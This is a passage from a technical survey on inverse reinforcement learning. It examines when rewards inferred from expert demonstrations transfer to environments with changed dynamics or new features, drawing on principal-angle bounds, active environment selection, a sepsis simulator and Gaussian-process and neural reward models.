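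The estimate was only 0.19 from the truth, but the method guarantees much less accuracy than that. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so after six pieces of feedback the method could not rule out that the person preferred the other policy.

### Averaging over the feasible set

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, a later paper by the same two researchers, says that planning for the worst case may be too conservative. Its method instead chooses the policy with the lowest average regret over the feasible set.

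The average regret is simple to minimise. In the formula for regret, the value of the best policy doesn't depend on which policy one chooses, and the value of the chosen policy is linear in the reward. Minimising the average regret is therefore the same as planning once with the average of all the rewards, called the reward centroid.

The feasible set is infinitely large, so one must first decide which part of it to average over. Lazzati and Metelli show that letting each reward vary between −1 and 1, an obvious choice, makes some policies optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. They put limits on v and A instead, which gives every policy an equal share.

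For an entropy-regularised expert, the centroid then follows almost immediately from the formula for the feasible set. The values of v are spread evenly around zero, so they average out, leaving λ log π(a|s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the corresponding advantage remains. For an optimal expert, the rescaled centroid gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other action in each state the expert visited. In unvisited states, the paper's algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions.

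The user can compute all of this without knowing the source dynamics, and needs only a modest amount of data. Suppose an optimal expert visits 20 states, each on at least 10% of trajectories. By the paper's formula, 60 trajectories are then enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

However, λ log π(a|s) is the reward that failed in the two-button example when someone swapped the controls. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues found it unreliable in new environments, but defend it as the best choice on average when nothing else is known about the reward.

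The test of the centroid used a 10 × 10 grid with four arrow actions and a fifth for staying put. In the target environment, the arrows work in reverse, so "left" moves the agent right. Some versions also block off certain cells. One expert takes a few steps to the right and then stops.

With the centroid, the agent tried to return to the cells the expert had visited and repeat the expert's actions there. Its policy closely resembled one built to match how often the expert took each action in each cell, as nearly as the new dynamics allow. A direct copy of the expert's policy, which acts at random in unfamiliar cells, behaved in a way the paper calls "quite meaningless". Planning with an arbitrary feasible reward gave behaviour that had little to do with the expert's.

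This evidence is limited because the comparison uses pictures of policies and doesn't measure regret against a true reward. It shows only that behaviour under the centroid reward still looks like the expert's. The arbitrary reward may also have been an unfairly weak competitor. The appendix describes drawing the advantages of the other actions from between −0.5 and 0.5, but a positive advantage would make an action better than the expert's, which no feasible reward allows.

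A reward that preserves the expert's actions may also fail to preserve the expert's aim. Suppose the expert moves right along a row of five cells and then stays in the last one. If the arrows are reversed, so that "left" moves the agent right, an agent in the first cell can reach the last by pressing "left" four times, earning nothing on the way and 1 per step after that. It can also press "right", collect 1 for copying the expert, and land in a cell to the left that the expert never visited. It then collects 0.2 for stepping back and can repeat the loop. At γ = 0.7 the walk is worth 0.80 and the loop 2.24, so the agent never reaches the last cell. At γ = 0.95 the walk is worth 16.3 and the loop 12.2, so the agent walks to the last cell.

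### What caution costs

Suppose the observer at the junction has narrowed the driver's possible reward functions to two. The driver gets either −1 for each minute of travel or +10 for joining the motorway. During the roadworks, the motorway takes 50 minutes and the back road takes 30. The table gives the average regret of several methods under each reward, excluding any entropy bonus.

| Method | Trips on the motorway | Regret if the driver dislikes minutes | Regret if the driver likes the motorway |
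| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan with −1 per minute | None | 0 | 10 |
| Plan with +10 for the motorway | All | 20 | 0 |
| Copy the driver | 88% | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Centroid of the whole feasible set | All | 20 | 0 |
| Robust choice between the two rewards | One in three | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The robust choice guarantees a regret of no more than 6.7, the lowest guarantee of any method in the table. But if the observer is 90% sure that the driver simply wants a quicker trip, planning with that reward has an average regret of only 1. The robust choice then adds nearly six units of regret on an average trip. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a crash, but is hardly justified if the worst outcome is a dull route.

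The centroid offers no such protection. It sends the car on to the motorway every time, because it rewards only copying the driver's choice at the junction. Averaging just the two rewards in the table sends the car down the back road every time. The result therefore depends heavily on which rewards the observer averages, and the observer must choose them without help from the data.

### Do the two sides disagree?

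Those who want to re-use inferred rewards can reply to the argument from misspecification that a slightly imperfect expert leads to only a slightly worse policy. Villin and colleagues first prove their transfer guarantees for an expert who fits the assumed model perfectly, then extend them to experts who do not, for example because the observer has the wrong value for the expert's randomness. The extended guarantees add an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, meaning how much value the expert loses compared with the model's ideal expert. There is also some experimental support from Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), whom Skalse and Abate themselves cite. They found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

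This result is consistent with the theorem that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or dynamics can be ruinous, because the two measure regret differently. Villin and colleagues bound regret in units of reward. Multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change Skalse and Abate's distance, so that distance can only bound regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

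If no reward can be larger than 1, both rewards in the example where the agent slips once in 100 moves must be divided by 199, so that the misleading reward gives at most 1 for a diagonal move. A machine that walks the wrong way on the dry floor then loses 2/199 per step, or about 0.1 in total with γ = 0.9. This regret is small in units of reward, but it is the largest possible under the scaled reward, because the machine has chosen the worst policy.

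The assumptions also differ. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, with a limit on the size of the weights. This excludes the extreme rewards and the dependence on the next state that the slippery floor example requires. They also observe the expert under several dynamics, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward and use only one source environment. Both results can be correct, and a user has to decide which assumptions are closer to their own case.

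The reply has a practical weakness when the demonstrations come from people. An error proportional to the expert's suboptimality is reassuring only if that suboptimality is small, and nobody can measure it without knowing the true reward. The expert who gives up 89 for a later reward of 100 looks nearly ideal to an observer who knows that γ is 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.95 and knows both amounts sees a net gain of 6, so each refusal looks like a substantial mistake. But an observer who assumes 0.95 and has to infer the later reward sees no mistake, because a reward of 94.7 explains the same choices perfectly.

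## How far the dynamics can change before the fitted policy falls short

Rolland and colleagues' test for whether two environments reveal a reward gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the observer knows exactly how the experts behave. With a finite number of recordings, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the two environments pass the test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example in which it is the exact negative of the true reward.

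### A reward with the wrong sign

The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. The experts choose between two actions and are entropy-regularised with λ = 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state, "stay", raises it by a small amount β.

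The first expert's actions have no effect, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. It acts at random, and would do the same with the opposite reward. The second expert has a slight reason to avoid "stay". With β = 0.01, it avoids "stay" 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% for an expert with the opposite reward. An observer would need to see about 130,000 choices in the bad state to tell the two rewards apart with 95% confidence.

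Suppose the observer settles on the wrong reward function, which gives −1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The first expert is optimal under this reward, and the second loses only about 0.0001 in total. The rank condition also holds, as it does for any β above zero.

In a third environment, the actions matter a great deal. "Stay" keeps the agent in the bad state for certain, the other action takes it to the good state, and it never leaves the good state again. A machine that plans with the reversed reward chooses "stay" 96% of the time. Its regret is about 9.6 if it starts in the bad state and 0 if it starts in the good one, for an average of 4.81. (The paper's formula for the third environment contains a slip and, as printed, gives a regret of about 1.1. The dynamics described here reproduce the reported 4.81.)

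The demonstrations revealed almost nothing about what the experts wanted, because the experts' actions hardly affected where they ended up. One source environment usually led to the bad state and the other usually led to the good one, almost regardless of what the experts did.

### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measurement. With two states and two actions, a reward is four numbers, or a point in four-dimensional space. Adding the same constant to all four never changes behaviour, so ignoring that direction leaves three dimensions. In any one environment, potential shaping moves the reward along a straight line. Every point on the line through the true reward explains the expert's behaviour in that environment equally well.

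Each environment has its own line, and the lines for two environments cross at the true reward. An observer who knows both lines exactly can find that point, however small the angle θ between them. In practice the observer knows each line only to within some error r, so each line becomes a tube. The inferred reward may be anywhere in the overlap between the two tubes, which gets longer as the lines get closer to parallel. The inferred reward can be as far as r / sin(θ/2) from the true one, which is 1.4 times the error at 90 degrees, 11 times at 10 degrees and 115 times at 1 degree.

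In the example, the true and reversed rewards are 2 units apart, and this difference lies entirely along the first environment's line. The table shows how much of the difference remains in each environment after removing the part due to shaping there, with β = 0.01.

| Environment | Angle to the first environment's line | Remaining difference between the rewards | Regret from planning with the reversed reward |
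| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.4° | 0.013 | about 0.0001 |
| Third | 49° | 1.51 | 4.81 |

With more states, the lines become flat spaces with many dimensions, and two such spaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to those already used, until none are left. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is a form of shaping in both.

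The second principal angle is therefore the smallest one that matters. If it is zero, the two environments share a blind spot, meaning a change to the reward (other than a constant) that affects behaviour in neither. The rank condition only requires this angle to be nonzero. The largest principal angle measures the worst mismatch between the two environments' blind spots. One can compute all the angles from the dynamics alone, before observing any expert, and small errors in the estimated dynamics cause only small errors in the sines of the angles.

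### Two guarantees and their constants

Suppose that two experts with the same reward act in different environments, and that under the inferred reward each has a regret of at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy planned with that reward then satisfies, under any dynamics whatever,

regret ≤ ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two source environments, and η and σ are constants. The proof first uses the experts' small regret to show that the inferred reward is close to the true one, up to shaping, in each source environment. The geometry of the tubes then limits the distance between the two rewards, up to a constant. Finally, a small distance between rewards implies a small regret in any environment.

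Their other theorem needs only one expert, but it covers only environments close to the source:

regret ≤ (2/η) × max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max )

D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between source and target. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the part that depends on θ_max, which reflects what behaviour in the source environment cannot reveal about the reward. That part grows with sin² θ_max, which is 0.0003 at 1 degree, 0.03 at 10 degrees and 0.25 at 30 degrees, so slight changes in the dynamics should worsen the policy only a little.

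Suppose the controls in the two-button example become faulty instead of fully swapped, so that each button has the other's effect with probability p. A machine that plans with the stored advantages always presses "right". This remains the best choice until p reaches 0.5, so the machine has no regret until then. Above 0.5, its regret is 9 × (2p − 1), which is 1.8 at p = 0.6 and 9 at p = 1. How far the dynamics can change therefore also depends on how strongly the expert preferred one option. If the two buttons had been almost equally good in other respects, a much smaller fault could have reversed the choice.

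Neither theorem gives usable numbers. For an entropy-regularised expert, the ratio of the guaranteed regret to ε̂ grows exponentially with the horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the expert looks. In a world with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, uniform starts and rewards between −1 and 1, the two-expert formula gives a ratio of about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ even if θ₂ is a right angle. Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the exponential part alone by 5 × 10¹¹. The number of demonstrations needed in the analysis grows with the inverse square of ε̂, so nobody could collect enough to make this bound useful.

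The exponential comes from actions that the expert almost never takes. The observer can learn about such an action only from how rarely it occurs, and the proof has to cover the rarest case, which in this small world is about once in a trillion choices. This gets worse when the expert is less random, and the argument fails for a perfectly optimal expert. If the expert instead follows a rule based on a different measure of randomness, Tsallis entropy, bad actions are less rare and the ratio falls to about 3.5 × 10¹². But the observer cannot choose this rule for convenience, because it is an assumption about how the expert behaves.

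Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these worst-case conditions are sufficient but perhaps far from necessary. The theorems are more useful as a guide to choosing environments. An observer who has a choice should look for sources with a large second principal angle between them, or a source whose largest principal angle with the target is small.

### Two experts in the wind

To test the two-expert theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a 6 × 6 gridworld with wind. The agent chooses one of four directions, and the wind then pushes it one cell further with probability β. One expert acts in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The true reward is +1 or −1 for ten randomly chosen pairs of cell and action, and zero for the rest.

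The wind strength ranged from 0.01 to 1.0, and the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 1,000,000, each 100 steps long. At 0.01, the two experts' environments are nearly identical. The second principal angle between them grows as the wind gets stronger.

They then planned with the inferred reward in two new environments. One has a full-strength south wind. The other has no wind, but its controls are rotated, so that "right" moves the agent down, "up" moves it right, and so on. Regret fell in both environments as the experts' wind got stronger, and fell more with the rotated controls. That fits the earlier swapped-controls example.

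The results support the theorem's claim about angles, but the approach needs a lot of data. A million demonstrations is 100 million recorded steps per expert, in a world with only 144 unknown rewards. When the angle was small, the inferred reward also depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting guess, as one would expect if the tubes overlap for a long stretch and the algorithm can stop anywhere in it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest reducing the number of unknowns, as Abbeel and Ng did with features. These experiments did not test the one-expert theorem.

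### Choosing where to watch the expert

If some environments reveal far more than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin and colleagues study a learner with a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. This is realistic when the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is scarce. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

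Their method works as follows.

1. Watch the expert in each environment in rotation for a while, as a warm-up.
2. Fit the reward weights to all the demonstrations so far.
3. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best policy there would respond to a change in the weights, in every possible direction, and compare this with the information already collected about that direction.
4. Watch the expert in the environment where this comparison shows the most left to learn, then return to step 2.

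The calculation in step 3 shows both how much we can learn from the expert in an environment and how much errors in the weights matter there. If the best policy responds strongly to a particular change in the weights, we can learn a lot about that change from the expert's choices, but an error of the same kind also leads to high regret when planning in that environment. So the environment where we could still learn the most from the expert is also the one where the current guarantee on regret is weakest.

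Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in any target environment, whether or not it was on the list, has two parts:

regret ≤ (a part that shrinks in proportion to 1 / number of demonstrations) + (a part that does not shrink)

The part that does not shrink comes from changes to the reward that affect behaviour in the target but in none of the listed environments. The unknown reward for state A in the two-button example was like this, and more demonstrations in the old environments would never have revealed it. The size of this part depends on the largest principal angle between what the listed environments reveal and what the target requires, much as in the one-expert theorem, and it is zero when the target is on the list.

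The part of the regret that shrinks does so faster than ε̂ in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis. Halving this part takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas halving ε̂ takes four times as many. After the warm-up, the rate also does not depend on the number of environments on the list. By contrast, a learner that rotates through 100 environments, only one of which is informative, uses 99 of every 100 demonstrations on the others.

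These guarantees also rest on conditions that real data would hardly ever meet. For the horizon and features in the paper's experiments, the warm-up formula requires at least millions of demonstrations, but the experiments used 100. The extension to imperfect experts requires the reward weights that the expert appears to follow to be within 1/R of the true ones, and R in those experiments is 202,000. If the true weights have length 1, the observer's value for the expert's randomness must then be accurate to about five parts in a million. The result that regret grows in proportion to the expert's suboptimality holds only when the weights are this close.

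### A thousand unseen dynamics

The experiments are more encouraging than the constants. Villin and colleagues generated lists of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and used principal angles to control how much the environments differed. In "uniformly diverse" lists, they aimed for every pair to differ by about the same amount. In "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some environments resembled each other while others had no close match. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, then measured its largest regret over 1,000 randomly generated dynamics that were not on the list.

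| Method | Largest regret × 100, uniformly diverse list | Largest regret × 100, arbitrarily diverse list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
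| Direct copy of the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One robust policy copied from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice is only slightly better than simple rotation when the environments on the list differ evenly, but it reduces the largest regret by about a third when they differ unevenly. It concentrates its demonstrations on environments that resemble many others and on the most isolated one.

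The rows for a single environment matter most for anyone who hopes to re-use a reward from ordinary recordings. A reward inferred in one environment did worse than simply copying the expert's policy, on both kinds of list. In these tests, every state and every action had its own weight, so nothing prevented the inferred reward from absorbing the source dynamics. The advantage of IRL appeared only when the learner saw the expert under several dynamics. (When all ten environments on a list revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on that list.)

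The principal angles predict these results less well than the two-expert theorem might suggest. The average second angle between pairs was about 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse lists and under 2 degrees in the uniformly diverse ones, yet regret was much lower with the uniformly diverse lists. This is probably because the second angle describes only two environments at a time. It is zero whenever both environments in a pair leave the same aspect of the reward undetermined, even if a third environment on the list reveals it. An observer with ten environments should therefore check what all of them reveal together, rather than just look for the best pair.

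All these regrets are small compared with the total reward a policy collects. With rewards of the size used here, an agent acting at random would collect up to about 9 over the 100 steps, compared with a regret of 0.126. The comparison between methods is informative, but it comes from problems in which even poor choices lose little reward.

### A hundred mazes

Villin and colleagues also tested their method on lists of 100 mazes. The agent earns a reward for reaching one of three goal cells and waiting there, and the mazes differ only in their walls. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to lower its largest regret on any maze in the list to the level rotation reached with 100. By then, rotation had visited every maze once and the active learner had seen at most 20 of them. With a warm-up, the active learner caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

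The warm-up never helped in these tests. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, spending a third of the demonstrations on it raised regret by about 15%. So the best-performing version is not the two-phase one for which Villin and colleagues prove their main guarantees. They also tried choosing all the environments in advance, which avoids recalculating between demonstrations. This worked nearly as well as active choice in some of the randomly generated problems, but worse than rotation in the mazes.

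The active learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off all three goals. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable cells is better than any other. One such demonstration can rule out many false reward functions. A designer who chose only sensible-looking tasks for the expert would miss this evidence.

The older "environment design" method in the table comes from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022). It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and, for each environment, finds the policy with the lowest average regret over that distribution. It then watches the expert in the environment where this lowest average regret is highest.

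In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the expert always goes to the same goal, so an observer never learns about the other two. By changing the walls between demonstrations, the method located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds. They also prove that if the highest average regret falls to zero, planning with the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in every available environment. They don't say how many demonstrations this takes.

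Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule generally avoids unsolvable environments, because no policy has much regret there. They count this as an advantage, but the later results suggest it may be a weakness. The newer method did better both in the mazes and on the 1,000 unseen dynamics. Two of the three people who designed the older method took part in the comparison, so they had little reason to handicap it. The newer method also needs much less computation. To choose the fiftieth demonstration from 100 mazes, the older method has to solve roughly 5,000 planning problems, while the newer one reuses policies it has already computed.

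Both methods require changing the dynamics and asking the expert to try again, which a researcher can do in a simulator. A researcher with a fixed archive of recordings can only check what the archive doesn't cover.

### A worse reward and a slightly better policy

The bounds above connect errors in the reward to regret, but in practice the connection can be loose. Hao and colleagues show this with a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator has 128 states and eight combinations of three treatments. The target environment differs in its dynamics, discount factor and amount of randomness.

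They handle potential shaping by assuming that the reward for giving no treatment is known in every state, which supplies the one number per state that an expert's policy does not determine. The remaining difficulty is statistical, because in the hardest test the learner has only 2,500 episodes from the source, plus 25,000 from the target that show how patients respond there.

The standard modular method infers the reward from the source data, then uses it to plan in the target. The coupled method fits the source and target together, so that errors left over from fitting the source data have less effect on the target policy. The coupled-offset method starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction.

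| Method | Regret in target | Squared error in reward | Squared error in target state values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modular | 0.171 | 5.63 | 83.4 |
| Coupled-offset | 0.168 | 18.62 | 6.4 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 4.76 | 6.7 |

The coupled-offset method has more than three times the reward error of the modular method but almost the same regret (about 2% lower). The same happened at two other levels of randomness in the target.

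Hao and colleagues trace the large reward error to the no-treatment option. To convert the fitted values into rewards, the method subtracts the value of no treatment from the value of each other option in the same state, so an error in the no-treatment value carries over to all seven other options. The average squared error in the no-treatment values was 489.2 for the coupled-offset method and 121.8 for the coupled method, although the two were almost equally accurate when options were weighted by how often they appeared in the source data.

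A shared mistake of this kind may not affect the choice of treatment. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for no treatment, 5 for drug A and 3 for drug B, and only the immediate reward matters. If both drugs are overrated by 4, the average squared error over the three options is 10.7, but the machine still chooses drug A and loses no reward. If drug A is underrated by 1.1 and drug B is overrated by 1.1, the average squared error is only 0.8, but the machine chooses drug B and loses a reward of 2.

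Shared mistakes can still do harm. If both drugs were underrated by 6, the machine would give no treatment and lose 5.

The result also does not show that a reward with an error of 18.62 is safe to re-use, because the coupled-offset method never plans from that reward alone. It takes its policy from action values fitted jointly to the source and target data. Someone who extracted the reward and planned with it in a third hospital would not have those action values to correct for the error, and might get a much worse result than the 0.168 in the table.

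The reward error is also an average over the source data, so it can be small even when the reward is badly wrong in rare states. If a state accounts for one source step in 1,000 and its reward is wrong by 30, it adds only 0.9 to the average squared error. Under new dynamics, most steps might be in that state.

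## Whether the features cover what matters in the new situation

The guarantees for changed dynamics don't apply to target environments with new properties that the features don't record, such as ice or trams. Properties that always occurred together in the source environment can also occur separately in the target.

### What the features leave out

Abbeel and Ng allowed for features that miss part of the reward. Write the true reward as

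R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s)

where e(s), the residual, is whatever the weighted sum gets wrong in state s. Abbeel and Ng state that the learner then does worse than the expert by at most an amount of the order of the largest residual. Over a whole journey, the residuals can raise or lower any policy's value by at most max |e(s)| / (1−γ). In the worst case they lower the learner's value and raise the expert's, so

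extra loss ≤ 2 × max |e(s)| / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 0.01 allows an extra loss of 2, when no policy can earn more than 100.

The maximum in that bound is the largest residual over the states of the source environment. If the weights are exactly right, a planner that reuses them in a target environment has a bound of the same form, but it depends on the largest residual in the target. Recordings from the source give no information about the size of that residual.

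Suppose the driver at the junction loses 1 for every minute on the road and a further 2 for every minute on ice. The features count only minutes, and all the recordings come from summer, so the residual is zero everywhere in the source and an observer can learn the weight of −1 per minute perfectly. In winter, roadworks stretch the motorway trip to 50 minutes and ice covers all of the 30-minute back road. The driver would lose 50 on the motorway and 90 on the back road. The car plans with −1 per minute, so it takes the back road and has a regret of 40.

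The residual can also be zero in the source because an existing feature happens to match a missing one there. For example, a driver on a two-lane road might earn 1 per step for being in the emptier lane, while the only feature is "in the right lane". If the right lane was always emptier during the recordings, a weight of 1 on that feature fits them perfectly, and they give no sign that a feature is missing. When a jam later fills the right lane, the residual is −1 in that lane and +1 in the other.

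### Two features that always coincide

Adding the missing feature does not solve the problem. Suppose the learner has both "in the right lane" and "in the emptiest lane" as features. On the source road, both are 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same rewards. These pairs fit any number of demonstrations from that road equally well, but they give different rewards once the right lane is jammed.

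| Weight on "right lane" | Weight on "emptiest lane" | Reward in the jammed right lane | Reward in the clear left lane | Planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Left |

The projection form of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm always ends up in the middle row. The expert's feature expectations, measured as shares of time, are (1, 1). If the learner starts by always driving in the left lane, its feature expectations are (0, 0). The weights are the expert's expectations minus the learner's, which gives (1, 1), or 0.5 each after scaling them to add up to 1. No starting point can produce unequal weights, because the two features are equal in every state and therefore have equal expectations under every policy. The max-margin form also splits the weight evenly, because it limits the Euclidean length of the weights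 and an even split gives the widest margin for a given length.

On the jammed road, the planner therefore rates the lanes equally. It may stay in the jam for the whole journey and earn no reward, whereas the driver would have earned 1 at every step.

The even split reflects how the designer wrote the features, not what the driver wants. If the designer adds a third feature, "in the lane next to the exit", which is the right lane again, each feature gets a third of the weight, and the jammed lane scores twice as high as the clear one. If the designer keeps the original two features but records "right lane" as 0.5 rather than 1, that feature gets half the weight of the other, and its contribution is halved again because its value is 0.5. The clear lane then scores four times as high as the jammed one.

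*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* recommends averaging over the rewards that fit the behaviour. This doesn't help if the average treats every split between 0 and 1 as equally likely, because the result is again half and half.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports the same problem with a robot arm, a laptop and a cup. The feature to be learned belonged to the laptop, but all the models trained on corrections to the robot's movements attached it to the area where the laptop and the cup had stood at the start. Moving the laptop could distinguish between these explanations, just as a single recording of the driver in a right-lane jam would settle the question on the road.

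### How many features to use

Abbeel and Ng point out that if every pair of state and action has its own feature, a weighted sum can express any reward, so the residual is always zero. But the weight for one cell gives no information about any other cell, so the learner has no basis for scoring a state that the demonstrations do not cover. With one feature for each of the 16,384 cells in the 2004 gridworld, their theorem would require about 44 million trajectories, compared with 100,000 with one feature for each of the 64 regions. The old weights would not apply to a new map, because its cells are different.

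A short list of hand-picked features can apply on any map. It also needs less data, as the 2004 gridworld experiment showed when the learner was given the regions that mattered. The drawback is that the effect of anything missing from the list goes into the residual.

A longer feature list leaves less out but contains more features that coincide in the source. If the right lane is also the emptiest lane in the source, a learner with both features cannot distinguish which one explains the driver's choice. Giving the learner only one of them removes the ambiguity, but the inferred reward is correct only if that feature is "emptiest lane". Source data alone cannot identify the best list, so researchers have looked for ways to build good features automatically and have tested the results on new maps and roads.

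### Building features out of smaller ones

Even a complete list of properties may not be enough if the reward depends on how they combine. For example, a driver might like speed in the left lane (+1), dislike it in the right lane (−1), and not mind driving slowly in either (0). The features "fast" and "right lane" describe every case, but a weighted sum of them gives "fast" the same value in both lanes, so it is off by at least 0.5 in at least one case, whatever the weights. Adding a combined feature, "fast and in the right lane", allows the sum to match every case exactly.

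In 2010, Levine and colleagues proposed an algorithm that starts from a large collection of simple features, forms logical conjunctions of those that seem relevant to the expert's behaviour, and returns both the new features and a reward. One can then apply the reward in any environment where the simple features still have a meaning.

Levine and colleagues tested their method on a simulated highway with two kinds of driver. The "lawful" driver drives fast except in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars. Videos show the learned policies on a new stretch of highway. The table gives their scores for the lawful driver.

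| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted planner, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

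Abbeel and Ng's method imitated five driving styles well in 2004, but here it does hardly better than random. Levine and colleagues attribute the failure of maximum margin planning, which also relies on a weighted sum of features, to the large number of irrelevant features. The same explanation probably applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

The boosted planner is a version of maximum margin planning that adds new features by training classifiers. It matches the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, but the videos show it sometimes speeding in the right lane, which is the one thing that expert avoids. Average speed alone would have suggested that the planner had learned the task.

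### Predicting rewards from similar states

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points. Here it predicts the reward of a state from the rewards of states with similar features. The algorithm also learns how much each feature counts towards similarity.

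1. Choose a set of reference states, namely all those on the expert's paths plus some random ones.
2. Guess their rewards and the importance of each feature.
3. Fill in the reward of every other state from the reference states that resemble it.
4. Work out how an entropy-regularised expert would act under that reward, and adjust the guesses so that the observed actions become more likely and the reward stays simple. Then return to step 3.

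The gridworld test, "objectworld", uses a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects placed at random. 30% of moves don't go in the intended direction. The reward is positive in cells that are within three cells of one colour and within two of another, negative in cells that are close only to the first colour, and zero elsewhere. Other colours don't affect the reward. The features record the distance to the nearest object of each colour. In yes-or-no form (such as "is there a red object within five cells?"), there are 128 features with two colours and 768 with twelve.

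Levine and colleagues measured regret on the map where the expert had acted and on four new random maps, repeating each test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, their new method consistently did as well as the true reward, even as they added distracting colours. Their 2010 algorithm did worse, probably because it assumes an optimal expert and these experts made mistakes.

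Their highway test is the more instructive one. The driver goes as fast as possible but never at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Each demonstration lasts 32 steps. On the training road, with yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the older methods. On new roads it was far better. The older methods had found rewards that produced reasonable driving in the source but were not expressed in terms of police and speed together. A small regret in the source therefore doesn't show that a learner has found the right features. (Results with human demonstrations were similar.)

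Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and that older methods should do about as well when someone already knows good features.

The Gaussian process also relies on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) includes a test, "binaryworld", where this is false. Every cell is red or blue, and a cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Repainting one cell can therefore turn the best kind of block into the worst, and two equally good blocks can differ in eight of their nine cells.

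There are 512 possible blocks. The Gaussian process recovered the reward for some of the blocks that appeared in the demonstrations but was inaccurate for those that did not. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a neural network, which learned something close to the counting rule and did much better on both the training map and new ones. In objectworld, however, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to perform as well.

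Each method did best on the benchmark its own inventors designed. If a combination of features never occurred in the demonstrations, a method has to extrapolate that combination's reward, and it succeeds when the true reward has the form the method was designed for.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave a larger network only the raw map, showing which object is in which cell, so it had to learn distances and neighbourhoods from that. With enough demonstrations, it approached the performance of the hand-made features, which it could not have beaten because they defined the true reward.

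These tests are more than ten years old. Their new maps and roads only rearranged familiar objects, and no test added a new kind of object, such as an ambulance on a highway where the learner had seen only police and civilian vehicles.

### Letting language say what matters

Some recent work still extracts features from behaviour alone. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers the features and their weights together by looking for a reward that a few features can express, and its policies were near-optimal in two new environments. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) looks for features that also apply in the new environment. It proposes learning from two simulated ants, each with a different pair of legs disabled, and basing the reward on the torso, which works the same way in a third ant with another pair disabled.

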